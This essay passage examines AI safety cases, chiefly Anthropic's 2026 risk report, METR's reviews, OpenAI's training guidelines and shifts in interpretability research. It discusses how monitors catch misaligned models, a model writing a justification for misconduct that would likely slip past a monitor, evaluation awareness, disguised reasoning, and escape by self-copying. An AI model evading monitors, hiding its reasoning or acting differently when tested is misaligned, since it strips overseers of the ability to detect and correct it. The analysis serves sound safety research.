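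Finally, Anthropic says that it has stress-tested its alignment assessment, that evaluation awareness does not spoil the results, that it probably hasn't trained the models to suit the assessment, and that misalignment would have had many chances to show itself. A surrogate of the model's internals is clearly useful here because it can help testers detect or suppress a model's unstated recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. Neither method requires a full account of the network, though each has its own error rate. Anthropic still lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

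These four pieces of evidence are not independent, so their effects on the odds of misalignment cannot simply be multiplied. If they were independent and each cut the odds by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But all four assume that a severely misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of misalignment somewhere, whether in earlier use, in experiments, in training or in the assessment. If that assumption is wrong, all four fail.

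### Many chances to catch a model

Anthropic's case for mitigation applies mainly to harm that it could still reverse. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic is watching. The company would then notice at least one and act on it. If each attempt has an independent chance d of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^k

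If d is 30%, a model that makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of being caught at least once. But this assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely when one model makes them all. If a fifth of misaligned models would use a method that the monitor never recognises, the chance of catching a model cannot exceed 80%, however many attempts it makes. Mythos 5 showed how this could happen when it wrote a justification for misconduct that would probably have got past Anthropic's monitor.

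Repeated attempts also help less when one success is enough. Anthropic deals separately with irreversible harm, which it thinks would most likely come from a model that copied itself out of the company or kept running secretly inside it.

Anthropic says it is less certain about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because rare behaviour is harder to find. Its argument relies partly on the models' limited abilities. A model would have to get many things right in succession to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and Anthropic thinks present models can't. That may well be true of Mythos 5, but the argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

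Claim 7, that the eight routes cover most of the danger, resembles the step in a reactor analysis where experts rank the physical processes that matter. Anthropic's staff found these routes by thinking hard about what could go wrong, but nobody can test the list for routes they missed. Competent people can miss some, as nuclear analysts did when they concentrated on large pipe breaks before the Three Mile Island accident.

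The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy, since a model able to deceive its developers could also write a reassuring review.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes to wording and methodology but kept all its conclusions.

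Mowshowitz writes in a heading that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, because a reviewer can think the conclusion is right for reasons other than the ones in the argument.

METR (2026) had come to a similar view in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would reveal a problem. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. It asked Anthropic to look more deeply into evaluation awareness and into misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

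METR was partly reassured because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence comes from actual use, so it avoids the problem of a model that behaves differently in tests. It is reasonable to rely on, but a safety case that needs it cannot be complete before release, and such evidence is of little help in detecting a model that waits for a rare opportunity. It was also unavailable for Model 2, which had no public users in July, though the company's own staff had used the model a great deal.

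METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the section on automated research. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR used a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic has not made public. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI sped it up. Anthropic had said, with less confidence than before, that the models had not crossed it.

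The two reviews covered different subjects, so they don't show that better access would have changed METR's view of misalignment. But a reviewer who has only the company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, and can't find out what the company left out. Mowshowitz raises the same problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*, although his verdict is moderately positive. He was sceptical of these reports at first and now finds them valuable, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. His verdict assumes that Anthropic didn't silently leave out the worst.

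### What developers planned in 2024

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which sorts arguments for a model's safety into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for systems far beyond human ability, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and his colleagues expected developers to start by arguing inability and to need the other arguments as models improved.

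Anthropic's report uses the first three: inability in Claim 1 and part of Claim 4, control in Claims 5 and 6, and trustworthiness in Claim 3. In Claim 1, which supports all the others, Anthropic argues only that its models are too weak to do harm undetected. It no longer argues that they are too weak to do harm in general, as developers could a few years ago.

None of the four types requires a mechanistic account, but a developer could use one to argue for trustworthiness. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic's Roger Grosse outlined three possible components of a safety case for a model capable of sabotage. One used mechanistic interpretability, another used controls on the model, and the third analysed the incentives that training had given it. These were hypothetical, and Anthropic did not commit to any of them.

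An argument from interpretability needs more than a probe with a good test record. The developer has to know what planning sabotage looks like inside the network and have grounds for believing that the model couldn't plan it in some other form. The second requirement is harder to meet, since even the network with only nodes A and B had a second pathway that a researcher could miss. A complete mechanistic account would meet this second requirement, and a proof covering every input might, but nobody has either for a large model.

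By August 2026 Anthropic had built its case without meeting that requirement. This doesn't make the case in the 2026 report worse, because it uses existing evidence rather than the evidence the company hoped to have when it wrote the 2024 outline.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

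Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. Evidence about a model's internals seems most useful in the investigations, because investigators want to know why the model did something, and several explanations usually fit what it did. But an explanation of one incident covers much less than an account of the whole network.

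OpenAI's choice of subject creates a problem that Anthropic's report mostly avoids. A safety case for a finished model covers a fixed set of weights. During training the weights keep changing, so the developer tests one version and must make a claim about later ones. The tested version is a surrogate for its successors, and the claim holds only as long as training changes nothing important. But a developer who tests repeatedly can stop the run when something important changes. A model can also cause harm before release, as the incidents of 2026 showed, so assessing only finished models would leave out part of the risk.

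| Proposal | What it asks developers for | Is a mechanistic account required? |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues' four types (2024) | An argument from inability, control, trustworthiness or AI advice | No, though one could support trustworthiness |
| Anthropic's interpretability outline (2024) | Internal evidence that a model is not planning sabotage | At least of the reasoning behind sabotage |
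| Anthropic's risk report (August 2026) | Evidence from behaviour, training and safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's guidelines (September 2026) | Technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations | Not among the three parts |

### Researchers who changed their aims

Meanwhile, the people best placed to supply a mechanistic account have turned to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. Smith and seven colleagues describe the new policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now tries to solve problems directly on the path to safe artificial general intelligence, picks those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment.

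One reason was a disappointing result earlier in 2025, when the team found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. A researcher trying to describe the network might accept that, since the autoencoders' features could still give a truer picture of it, but the probe is the better tool for catching harmful requests. The pragmatic position is that people can measure how useful a method is on a definite task, but it is hard to tell how close anyone is to full understanding.

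Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors, although the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

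Lindsey also gives a more urgent reason, which is that the written reasoning developers have relied on to monitor models may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Real incidents also keep occurring, and the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

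The team still studies how models think and how their training generalises, at several levels of abstraction. Finding the root cause of one unwanted behaviour is also mechanistic work, but with a narrow goal. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced Opus 4.6's Russian answers to faulty training examples without mapping the rest of the network.

### Is the mechanism the wrong target?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that seeking full mechanistic explanations was a mistake from the start, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They wrote that large networks are complex systems, which may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for people to understand. They proposed studying high-level patterns in the activations instead, much as scientists study weather without following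 every molecule.

The work on compact proofs gives this some support, since even tiny networks had many small errors that nobody could explain briefly. But it also produced a short explanation of many permutation networks, which supported guarantees that no test score could give. The critics may be right about whole language models but wrong about particular behaviours within them. Their alternative also shares a problem with deception probes, since a high-level pattern may hold only on the kinds of input where someone found it.

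Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take nearly the opposite view of the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and understand too little of the result to know what goals it will pursue once it is much more powerful. Every test takes place while people can still correct the system, but the result has to hold when they no longer can, and there may be no second attempt. In terms of the earlier formula, the two situations might share no queries, so a low error in one would not limit the error in the other. They propose that developers stop building such systems, because they don't expect interpretability to catch up in time.

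The decline of written reasoning is modest evidence for this worry. A model's written reasoning was a good surrogate for how it reached its answers when it had to write out its steps to solve hard problems. As models improved, they began to need this less, and a long record of success with older models would not have prevented the change. Pragmatic researchers can reply that people noticed the decline by measuring it and are building replacements. This is convincing as long as changes are gradual and developers keep measuring. It does not cover a sudden change, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case.

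Nearly everyone would use a sound mechanistic account if they had one. They disagree about how likely researchers are to get one soon, and whether developers should keep building stronger models without it. The Columbia engineers had to decide what to do with a model they knew was inadequate because they could not wait for a better one, whereas AI developers can wait, at a commercial cost.

### Drawing the boundary

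Safety engineers raise different objections, which would apply even to a well-understood model. Feakins and colleagues object to arguing mostly from a finished model's behaviour. This applies only partly to Anthropic's report, because one of its four arguments against hidden misalignment is about training. That argument is also one of those Anthropic is least confident in. Anthropic can mostly say that its training methods have not produced a disaster before, whereas an aircraft maker can explain why each part of the design makes a failure unlikely.

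The boundary of the system is another difficulty. The document assistant in the earlier example had one narrow task, but Anthropic's employees use Model 2 for almost any task that comes up in building AI. The range of queries changes whenever somebody thinks of a new way to use the model, so the total variation distance between tests and use can't stay small for long unless the company keeps adding tests or restricts the tasks.

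Model 2 generates training data, so its faults could pass into later models. Anthropic includes deliberate poisoning of such data among its eight routes, but ordinary mistakes could also be passed on. Buhl and colleagues' proposal is for companies that create frontier models, not for downstream developers who build products on them. The firm with the document assistant would need its own safety case for a model whose internals it probably can't inspect.

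The timing of a safety case also matters. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to show that a system is safe enough before they develop it (which includes designing, training and fine-tuning) or deploy it. OpenAI wants documents before a training run continues. Anthropic reviews a new model before letting staff use it, but its public report came out a month after the date it covered and described models that staff were already using.

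A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence if the safety argument fails, whereas Anthropic judges its own case, and its outside reviewers can object but cannot overrule it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the latest version of its safety policy drops an earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful to a company that is still learning, but it also means that when METR calls a supporting claim weak, Anthropic decides whether the weakness is serious enough to change its plans.
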